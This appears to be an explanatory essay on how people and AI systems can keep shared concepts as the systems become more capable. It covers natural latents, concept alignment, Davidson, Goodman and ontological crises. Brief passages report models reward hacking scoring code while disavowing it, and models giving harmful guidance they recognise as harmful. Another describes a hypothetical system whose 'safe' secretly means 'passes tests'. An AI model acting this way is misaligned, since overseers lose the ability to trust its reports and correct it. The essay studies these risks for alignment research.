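# Keeping concepts mutually intelligible as AI systems grow more capable than humans

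## What it means for people and AI systems to share a concept

People and an AI system are mutually intelligible when each can understand and use the other's concepts. People rely on this when they give a system instructions, and when they read its output or inspect its internal activity to find out what it is doing. Language models start with a fair amount of mutual intelligibility because they learn from text that people wrote. It is less clear how much remains once developers train the models on results that no person supplied, such as whether a program passes its tests, or once the models outperform everyone who would have to follow their reasoning on a task.

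Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have each worked on parts of this question, and they use its main words in different senses.

### Concepts, representations, ontologies and conventions

A concept is a way of grouping things, which a mind uses to predict, reason and act. Someone who has the concept of a bird can see an unfamiliar animal, classify it as a bird and expect it to fly off. Shea's 2024 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the concept, which refers to birds, from the thinker's "conceptions", the stored information about birds that the concept gives access to. A hunter and a pet-keeper have the same concept but different conceptions. On one account that Shea reports, two people communicate successfully when their thoughts refer to the same thing and they share some of the conceptions that matter in the context. Under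 this account, people can share a concept to different degrees without having identical minds.

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists mental representations (the default view in cognitive science), abilities such as telling cats from non-cats, and abstract objects (roughly, the meanings of words). The choice matters little for AI systems, except when asking whether some concepts are beyond human reach. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that there may be concepts humans never acquire because of their intellectual limitations, and objects that this makes no sense if concepts are mental representations. Defenders of the mental-representation view answer that a type of representation can exist even if no mind ever contains an instance of it, so both sides allow for such concepts.

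A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a brain or a model encodes something. In a language model, these patterns are long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four questions about any such pattern: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether later processing can read its format, and whether later processing uses it. For example, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a readable format even though the texture doesn't affect where the rat goes. Some definitions of representation require use. Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require both that the activity carries information about a property and that the system uses this information for the task.

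An ontology is the set of things and properties that a mind uses to model the world. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* repeats an example of how ontologies can clash, in which people care what happens to ghosts. A system that has worked out that there are no ghosts is in a difficult position if its task is to respect those people's wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Rudolf Carnap held that the choice of an ontology is a convention, which people settle by convenience. W. V. Quine denied that anyone can separate the conventional part of a theory from the rest.

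A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others follow it. David Lewis gave the standard account in 1969. He considered problems like that of two people who want to dine together and don't care which of two restaurants they go to, as long as they both choose the same one. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring problem of this kind, such as driving on the right. Everyone conforms and expects the others to. They have roughly the same preferences, and each wants everyone to conform if nearly everyone does. They would also have wanted everyone to follow some incompatible alternative if nearly everyone had followed that instead. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Tyler Burge objected that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only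 possible language still speak by convention, so the participants need not know of an alternative. Burge's amendment suits AI systems, which can settle into a convention through training without anything like Lewis's common knowledge.

The link between a word and what it stands for is arbitrary. Lewis modelled this with a simple signalling game, the lantern code of Paul Revere's ride, in which one lantern meant soldiers were coming by land and two meant by sea. The reverse would have worked as well. It is much harder to say whether the way words group things is equally arbitrary.

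### Modelling a concept, using it and grasping it

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to pick a safe plan for updating the hospital's software, and the system can sort a thousand plans into safe and unsafe just as the hospital's engineers would. The system then models the engineers' concept of "safe", but it may not use that concept when it picks a plan. Training may have tied its choices to whether the automatic tests pass, in which case its accurate prediction of the engineers' verdict has no effect on what it picks. The engineers may also be unable to grasp the grouping that does govern the choice. For example, the system might divide plans by some regularity in how faults spread through the network, for which nobody has a word. In either case, it would still answer questions about the word "safe" correctly.

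AI models can model a concept without using it to guide what they do. In an early example, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the independent AI evaluator METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, although the same models disavowed such strategies when asked. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measures a similar mismatch in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It counts cases in which a model scored at least 4 out of 5 for recognising a harm but also at least 3 out of 5 for giving harmful guidance. The rate was 4% for human trafficking and 79% for surveillance.

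These results could also mean that a model shares our concept of harm but gives more weight to the request for help. Similarly, a smoker can call smoking unsafe, mean what everyone else means by the word, and still smoke for other reasons. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares judgment and action more closely by asking a model, as an observer, which option in a scenario is right, and then placing it in a matched scenario as the agent and logging its action. Even so, a gap between the answer and the action doesn't establish the cause.

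Looking inside a model gives some evidence of whether it shares a human concept, but a concept can be readable from the model's internal activity without having much effect on its answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a probe, a simple classifier that reads from this activity whether a statement is true. The experiment split the activity into finer features and switched some of them off. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own answers flipped up to 27% of those answers. Removing equally many features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The experiment covered only one small model, Gemma 2 9B, and one concept, but human brains show the same pattern. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts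 of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

A correct definition is not enough to show that an AI system even models a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models of that time defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts they had just defined.

Failures on the human side can be just as hard to notice. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes a request to make a poster more appealing for a five-year-old. The requester has in mind less text and bolder shapes, but the AI system returns bright colours and cartoons. Two people would sort this out by talking. The requester would say the cartoons were not the point, and the designer would show a couple of alternatives. With an AI system, the user sees only the output and has to guess which part of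 the interpretation went wrong. Anyone can judge a poster at a glance, but the hospital's engineers may have no such check on an update plan.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws the concepts that people have and the concepts that machines have as two overlapping circles, H and M. The region H−M holds concepts that only people have, and M−H holds those that only machines have. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) starts from the same problem between cultures. The Korean word *jeong* means an attachment between liking and loving that is never romantic and grows only with time, and a foreigner has to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it. People from different cultures still have families and a wish to survive in common. People and machines don't, so Kim expects the gap between them to be wider. The usual example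 from M−H is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can perhaps explain the move in hindsight, in pages of detail, but according to Kim they do not know how to generalise it.

Kim places human values on the same diagram. Some lie in H−M, meaning machines have no vocabulary for them. A machine may already encode others in a form that people cannot yet read.

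The circles have sharp edges, which is slightly misleading if concepts are shared by degrees. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even for concepts in the overlap, such as sentiment or topic, careful inspection would show differences between the machine's version and the human one. They recommend neologisms, new words for such concepts, and predict that the gap will widen as systems become superhuman. But they assume that human and machine concepts differ, so their paper is not evidence that they do.

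*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares how people and 21 models ground the same concepts, meaning, roughly, which kinds of experience and association they connect with each one. On abstract concepts, the best models correlated with people at about 0.37, compared with about 0.92 between people, and larger models did not reliably do better. The comparison covers what people and models produce when prompted, so a model could score poorly and still use the word "justice" in ways nobody would find odd.

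### Why concepts might have to come before values

Most discussion of aligning AI with people concerns values, but Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that concepts have to come first, because people hold and state their values in terms of concepts. A young child believes that the taller of two glasses holds more juice even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may both want fair shares and still disagree about which shares are fair. The paper also describes an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. A system with that concept of a wolf could not properly carry out an instruction to protect wolves, even if it was designed to obey.

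Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already put the argument in mathematical form. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers the person's reward function R, meaning what the person is after. Given an observed path ζ, the standard method computes

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

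and assumes that the person plans with a correct picture T of how the world works. People in fact plan with a simplified picture, T′. Someone who has never heard of bike lanes may stand in one, and an observer who overlooks this will conclude that the person wants a bicycle to hit them. The remedy is to infer the wants and the picture together:

P(R, T′ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T′) · P(R, T′).

Skipping that step can lower the observer's performance on the true task by up to γ·|R|max/(1−γ)² times the largest difference between T and T′. |R|max is the largest possible reward, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor multiplying |R|max is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. This is an upper bound, and typical losses could be far smaller.

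To show that the error occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues imagined a woman called Alice, who prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard but does not realise that she could reach it through unlocked buildings, and so goes to a fast-food restaurant. They simulated her in three grid mazes, in only one of which she reached her preferred goal. The standard method concluded, confidently, that she preferred the other one. The joint method got it right, as did 70% of the 100 people who watched the same paths. (In the easier cases 98% or 99% of them did.)

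The demonstration is narrow. The researchers gave the joint method the one feature that Alice might have missed, whereas real life has countless candidates, and she arguably lacked a fact about some doors rather than a concept. The observer knew more than Alice and misread her by assuming that she knew the same things. This mistake is instructive because a system more capable than people would be in the observer's position.

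Rane and colleagues aim for concepts that match closely enough for people and AI systems to communicate as well as people do with each other. Two people can talk about apples even if one pictures a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one. Their standard assumes that both sides can hold the concept.

### Humans aligned to ants

Conitzer asks what happens when one side cannot grasp the other's concepts. Nobody can give examples of options that humans could not have imagined, so the thought experiment has humans take the place of AI systems and ants take the place of humans. The humans have somehow become aligned with the ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, and they write memoirs of their service.

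In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the colonies, they carry on with their tasks because their instructions never led them to study disease. Other humans, given more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters, cover the land with anteater farms to have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Under a more cautious arrangement, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal, and a fungus wipes out many colonies. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants off at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand physics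 would no longer be ants as they are.

If the humans in the story are limited to what ants can understand, the ants don't get their cure, but without that limit the ants have no say. This dilemma depends on the story's assumption that no teaching can close the gap between them. Conitzer grants that future AI may not stand to people as people stand to ants, because language, culture and some help from AI might let people understand much more than they can now. Conitzer still doubts that everything important would become understandable, and cites quantum physics, for which people have little good intuition even after a century. Yet physicists calculate with quantum mechanics very successfully, so a partial grasp may be enough for people to keep giving sensible instructions.

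### How training shapes a model's language

A language model gets its first vocabulary from pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Nearly all of that writing is by people and for people, and to predict it well the network has to model many of the concepts behind it. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example texts, such as good answers to questions. Like pretraining, this is imitation, and it pulls the model towards the language of the examples.

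In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, an automatic check decides whether the final answer is correct, and training makes the text that led to a correct answer more likely. No person needs to supply the solution, and the reward does not depend on whether anyone could follow the steps. The US standards agency NIST warns that reinforcement learning can also settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

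A reasoning model usually writes out its reasoning steps before it gives its answer, in text called a chain of thought. Because people can read this text, it is a natural place to look for problems. Its legibility, or how well a given reader can follow it, may differ between a human and another model. Some systems also do part of their reasoning internally without writing it out, which researchers call latent reasoning.

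To keep a model from wandering too far in training, developers often subtract a penalty from its reward in proportion to a KL divergence. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log[P(x)/Q(x)].

In training, P gives the current model's probabilities for each possible next piece of text, and Q gives the starting model's. The measure is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they diverge. It tracks changes in how probable words are, so a rare word could take on a new meaning without increasing the measure much.

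Language drift is the movement of a trained system's language away from ordinary human usage, in form or in meaning. Drift in meaning is harder to notice, and it is common in human science. As Rane and colleagues point out, "atom" comes from the Greek for indivisible and "planet" from the Greek for wanderer. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton could both talk about "motion" without being able to assess each other's claims. Scientists can learn a word's new meaning from colleagues. But if training shifts what "safe" stands for in a model, its sentences look the same as before, and nobody teaches its readers the new meaning.

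People can also lose the ability to understand a system when no existing word has changed its meaning, because the system has formed a concept that has no word. Shea notes that people have such concepts too and cannot readily express them. The system may then give a long and clumsy description, or it may use the nearest existing word, which then starts to change its meaning.

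## Theoretical reasons to expect different minds to form the same concepts

An AI system is more likely to form the same concepts as people if the world favours some concepts over others. There are several mathematical and philosophical arguments that it does, or at least that two minds in the same world cannot be completely unintelligible to each other.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known argument comes from John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he points out that little of a system's detail matters from a distance. A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. When balls bounce around in a closed box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until the starting positions are useless for prediction. The number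 of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, and these are nearly all that anyone outside the box can use.

The hypothesis consists of three claims. The first is that most physical systems have a summary of this kind, which is far smaller than the system and contains the information about it that is relevant far away. The second is that the concepts people use in everyday thought are these summaries. The third is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and hopes to prove much of the third.

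In an early simulation of a random network, between 3 and 10 numbers captured the information that one region of 110 variables carried about a distant region of the same size, according to a reader's summary in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. This supports the claim that summaries are small, but it provides little evidence about whether they match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

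Another reader distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis". Perhaps every good predictor needs some compact summary, but several different summaries would work, as rival scientific schools suggest. Quine had argued more generally that two theories can agree on every observation and still describe what lies behind the observations in completely different terms.

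### The natural latents theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this freedom does no harm. In its setup, two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about some observations but may explain them with entirely different latents (variables that nobody observes directly). Alice wants a guarantee that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

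Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the parts are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

In other words, for someone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. A latent satisfies redundancy if either part is enough to recover it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is roughly natural. An observer can measure the same temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk.

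The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

To see why naturalness is enough, fix any value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two quantities are always equal, because both are Alice's latent, and Bob must agree that they are because he makes the same predictions as Alice. Independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so each value of Bob's latent leaves just one possible value for Alice's.

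The other half of the proof uses the fact that Bob can choose an odd latent, such as X₁ itself. X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Bob could equally choose X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. When both reasoners have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information.

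### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.7, each equally likely beforehand, and Alice and Bob watch two batches of 100 flips. Alice's latent is the coin's bias. It satisfies mediation exactly, because once someone knows the bias, the first batch gives no further information about the second. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy. A batch with 30 heads favours 0.3 over 0.7 by a factor of (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion to one. Someone who guessed the bias from the more frequent side in a single batch would be wrong about once in 64,000 tries.

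Bob's latent is the exact sequence of flips in the first batch. It satisfies mediation but fails redundancy badly, because the second batch reveals the coin's bias but leaves about 88 bits of uncertainty about the order of heads and tails in the first. A latent can also fail by containing too little. "This is a coin" can be recovered from either batch, but it doesn't explain why two batches from the same coin tend to have similar numbers of heads.

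Bob can work out Alice's latent, the bias, by counting the heads in his sequence, but Alice cannot work out the sequence from the bias. If Alice is a person with a natural concept and Bob is an AI system with a far more detailed model, the theorem ensures that her concept can be recovered from the system's model, but it does not help her understand the rest of that model.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

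Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. Let H(A | B) be the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. The approximate form of the theorem is then

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε + H(Λ_Alice | X₁) + H(Λ_Alice | X₂),

where ε is the amount of dependence between X₁ and X₂ that Bob's latent leaves unexplained. For the coin, ε is zero and each batch leaves about 0.00006 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.00013. If the two possible biases were 0.49 and 0.51 instead, one batch of 100 flips would leave about 0.97 bits out of 1, and the bound would be worthless.

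In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and the latent to be recovered is whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. Seeing a second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the latent, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair, for which the two batches may well have different majorities. The theorem then bounds the error at about 0.12 bits.

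Some latents are close to natural but not recoverable. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave a good example, in which the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, yet still doesn't know the temperature. Both signs do reveal a coarser fact, roughly whether the room is above or below some threshold.

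Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a recoverable latent always exists in such cases, but a step was wrong. In August 2026 Lorell, working with language models, produced a computer-checked proof that the coarser latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the original's. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest the true factor is near 2. The difference matters in practice because, at a factor of 96, an original error of 0.02 bits allows an error of 1.9 bits, which is more information than a yes-or-no concept can contain.

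### What the theorem does not cover

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to relax. In the comments on the web version of *Natural Latents*, a reader hoped approximate agreement would be enough, so that people and a superintelligent system would have matching concepts wherever the system predicted only slightly better than they did. A coauthor replied that the theorem doesn't always hold when predictions differ slightly, although a version stated in terms of program length does.

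Large disagreements are a bigger problem for oversight. Suppose the hospital system, which picks update plans by a regularity in how faults spread through the network, has noticed that faults in two wards rise and fall together, but the engineers believe these faults are unrelated. The engineers then have no latent that accounts for the connection, so mediation fails on their side and the theorem does not guarantee that they can reconstruct the system's concept from their own. This is one form of what alignment researchers call ontology mismatch. The theorem is therefore least useful to people for concepts that explain patterns they have not noticed.

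The existence of a function also doesn't mean that anyone can find or compute it. Bob could encrypt his stored sequence of flips, and the bias would still be a function of what he stored. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the theorem provides translation "in principle" and that the two sides would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The theorem also leaves open whether Bob has a concept of bias at all, since he may never have counted the heads. Wentworth and Lorell address this with a less formal argument. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, so a mind with limited memory has a reason to store it. It is also the largest piece of information that every part reveals, so a mind that has to cope with missing data has a reason to track it. These are good reasons to expect the concept of temperature to be widespread,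 but they are weaker for a mind with enough memory to keep the whole sequence.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, a similar idea about neural networks, is based on measurements of the networks' internal activity. Natural latents have no comparable link to today's AI systems yet. In the same discussion, a co-author wrote that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

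### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that minds can differ only so far, and his argument doesn't assume that they make the same predictions. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) rejects the claim that some peoples or scientific eras have conceptual schemes so different from ours that nobody could translate between them. Davidson equated schemes with languages, and counted two languages as the same scheme if people can translate one into the other. He then asked what evidence could show that a creature's noises were a language if nobody could translate any of them. Anyone who treats the noises as speech has to treat the creature as having particular beliefs and desires, and an observer can't find out in any detail what it believes without also finding out what its words mean.

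Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme that fits the facts but can't be translated. A theory that fits all the facts is simply a true theory, he held, and we have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. For example, saying that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white already translates the German sentence.

Davidson illustrates partial failures of translation with a companion who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. The companion may have mistaken the position of the smaller mast, or may use "yawl" for the boats that others call ketches. To decide which, a listener has to assume that the companion sees well and is right about most other things. Davidson concluded that people can make sense of disagreement only against a background of agreement, and that no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference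 in opinion.

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes reality depend on what we happen to be able to understand. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could not understand general relativity, and if they reasoned as Davidson did, they would wrongly conclude that there was nothing there to understand. Nagel seems right that concepts beyond our understanding could exist. Davidson's argument is more convincing as an account of what people could have grounds to recognise as a concept.

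Even a fully successful version of this argument would establish little about AI systems. People already easily understand the sentences language models write, so the danger is drift in the meaning of a word such as "safe" rather than a total failure of translation. Davidson's way of settling the yawl case depends on the listener having a good view of the boat. When a system has far more information than its overseers about the plan it calls safe, they may be unable to tell whether it has detected something they missed or is using the word in a different sense.

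### Passing on a concept with a small seed

Davidson's interpreter starts with no translations, but most communication is much easier. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of telling a friend that avocados are edible. The speaker can convey what avocados are with a few examples or a short description, without listing every avocado in the world. Similarly, one line of a dictionary is enough to match the English and Chinese words for a horse, but explaining horses to people who have never encountered any would require describing the animal's anatomy and behaviour. Hu infers that a speaker transmits only a small seed, from which the listener regrows the concept using experience they already share.

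To make this precise, Hu uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. (As *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes, a short proof of the natural latents result carries over to this measure almost unchanged.) Write everything a mind has experienced as one long string I, and split it into parts P₁ and P₂ so that any two of the three strings are enough to reconstruct the third. The parts are candidate concepts. A clumsy split describes the same material twice, and Hu measures the waste as excess information:

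Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I).

A natural split has a small Δ, and few splits do. Ignoring a smaller term, at most about 2^L splits have a Δ of L bits or less. So if two minds had the same experience, a message of roughly L bits would be enough to identify which of these splits the speaker meant, even if the concepts themselves took millions of bits to write out.

The boundaries between concepts can also move as new experience arrives. The concept that can describe the experience most briefly absorbs it, and concepts may merge or split as a result. Greek astronomers, for example, once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and later recognised them as one object.

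The proposal explains well why communication between people takes so little effort, but it relies on shared experience and on both sides growing concepts in the same way. For example, the image classifier that attached the label "wolf" to snow received a seed of labelled pictures but grew the wrong concept from it. Also, no program can compute K(x) for every x, so real minds have to compare splits by the best compression they have found. Two minds that compress differently may prefer different splits.

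Hu also describes a trade-off in which a shorter seed requires more computation from the receiver. This makes it easier for people to communicate concepts to machines than the reverse. A system with enormous computing power might recover a human concept from a short hint, while a person might be unable to recover one of the system's concepts from an equally short hint.

### Values and social concepts

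The case for shared concepts is stronger for gears, gases and avocados than for justice. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal argued that a concept can be recovered from the world only if it depends mainly on the thing it describes, which is more plausible for "tree" than for "justice". Game theory may single out something like fairness, but the human concept of justice probably also reflects social instincts with a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. A mind without that history would have no particular reason to form the same concept.

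Wentworth accepts that needs and circumstances affect which concepts a mind uses. A tribe on an island near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. But Wentworth expects the available concepts to be discrete, so that no concept is arbitrarily close to "tree" and yet different from it. People learn what a word means from a few examples, which Wentworth argues would be impossible if every slight variation were a serious candidate. If this holds for values, people only have to point close enough to justice for an AI system, rather than define it perfectly.

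A critic replied that concepts might vary continuously. When a program must reproduce a picture of a dog with only 100 colours, for example, the best palette changes slightly with the measure of error, the algorithm, the dog and the camera angle. Wentworth answered that different clustering methods also draw slightly different boundaries, but they still find six clusters, or three, or two, with no continuum between those options.

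This answer allows for slight differences, which are not always harmless. Two foresters can work together even if they disagree about a few large shrubs. But if the system searches through thousands of update plans for the one that scores best, a difference between two notions of "safe" on one plan in a thousand may be a serious problem for the hospital.

The more persuasive reply is that social concepts become part of the world once people act on them. The commenter who raised the problem of justice also observed that a concept influential agents use can become natural because others need it to predict what happens. A system could hardly forecast strikes or court rulings without modelling what people consider unjust. Another commenter argued similarly that training on human writing rewards a model for learning the concepts behind it. Both points give good reason to expect AI systems to model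 human values, but much less reason to expect the systems to act on those values.

American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height, but this changed after the aeroplane was invented. A commenter saw this as the concept of ownership changing to suit a new need. Wentworth thought the concept stayed the same and people corrected a poor definition of it. If Davidson is right that no sharp line separates a change of concept from a change of opinion, there may be no fact about which description is correct, in which case it is hard to test the claim that human concepts come from a fixed, discrete set.

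### Observers with other senses and other tools

Some critics, for example in *Abstractions are not Natural*, doubt that very different minds would form the same concepts, and one obvious reason for doubt is that their senses may differ. The natural latents theorem allows Alice and Bob to have some observations they don't share, but it requires both to observe at least two of the same parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, in which almost any small patch of the frame reveals the bicycle's colour. An observer who sees only in black and white couldn't learn the colour from any of these patches. Detecting temperature depends less on having a particular sense, because skin, mercury and infrared cameras all respond to it. We should therefore expect very different observers to agree on temperature more readily than on colour.

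Some concepts that matter to people may not be recoverable from anyone's sensors. A reader of *Natural Latents* suggested having an AI system observe something on people's behalf, then reading the variable they care about from the system's latents, but noted that people often care about things that cannot be determined from ordinary sensor data. Whether a patient truly consented to an operation is plausibly one example.

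Even people with the same senses can organise the same surroundings differently. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by picturing how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moves against the stars. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal describes Edwin Hutchins's 1995 account, in which some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge. The navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above, according to the same account. Sharing a sea and sky was not enough by itself to give the two groups the same concepts. The anthropologists eventually understood the method, however, and could explain it to others.

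A more capable mind might also reach natural concepts that people have not reached yet. The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for this, since a concept can be natural before anyone has it. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and one commenter suggested that people today may be living in a "pre-0 culture" for concepts that a superintelligent system would find obvious. Children now learn zero easily, which is encouraging, but teaching it takes only a symbol and some practice. A superintelligent system's concepts may be harder to explain, more like Conitzer's example of quantum physics, which people can calculate with but still find unintuitive.

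## Theoretical reasons to expect concepts to diverge and translation to fail

Two speakers can agree about every object they have examined and still have different concepts. This old philosophical problem arises in almost the same form when people train an AI system on examples and hope it has learned what they meant.

### Agreement on past cases

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". In one version, from the lecture notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, an object is grue if it is green and has been observed before now, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence that all emeralds are green thus seems to support equally well the claim that they are all grue, which would mean that the next one dug up will be blue.

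Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions time, since whether a word's definition mentions time depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone has observed before now and green things that nobody has. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so the definition of "green" would mention time.

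According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from examples requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which a learner may extend to new cases, from the rest. Goodman's own test was whether people had long used a word to make successful predictions, as they have with "green" but not with "grue".

This test is hard to apply to AI systems because it depends on a community's history. A language model learns the human track record from its training text, but training on results gives it a second one, in which different groupings may have worked better. The hospital's system, for instance, could have a concept of "safe" that matches the engineers' concept for every plan they can check but means "passes the automatic tests" for all other plans. The engineers' past verdicts would fit both concepts equally well. In practice, people shown green things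 don't learn "grue", which supports Wentworth's view that minds consider only a few candidate concepts. But this is evidence about humans, and a machine would need similar biases to pick the same candidates.

Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and a translator who prefers rabbit parts can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each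 other, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

The philosopher Gareth Evans objected that the way words combine limits what they can mean. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", people should say "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot, and presumably they don't. A defender of the "rabbit part" translation can retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but each such change makes the translation manual more contrived.

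Quine's indeterminacy of translation is less of a threat to oversight than Goodman's new riddle of induction. Quine's rival translation manuals agree about everything the speakers would ever say or do, so someone who chose the wrong one would never be surprised. Goodman's "green" and "grue" fit all the emeralds observed so far equally well but give different verdicts on new cases, which are what people want an AI system to handle.

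### A goal whose terms disappear

A system that keeps learning may also replace its whole ontology, including the terms in which people stated its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent that believes in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model of the world.

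De Blanc's remedy is to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the old set of states, O₁ the new set, and U the utility function that gives the value of each old state. If a function φ turns each new state into an old one, the agent can value a new state by translating it and looking up the old value, which is U(φ(state)). De Blanc lets φ give probabilities rather than a single answer, and also looks for a second function, φ⁻¹, that translates in the other direction. (It need not be an exact inverse.)

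A good translation should preserve predictions. For each action x, let T₀ˣ be the old model's account of where the action leads and T₁ˣ the new model's. The requirement is that

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ.

The agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of the action there, and translates that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc imposes the same requirement in the other direction and adds that the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A program then adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize the total KL divergence.

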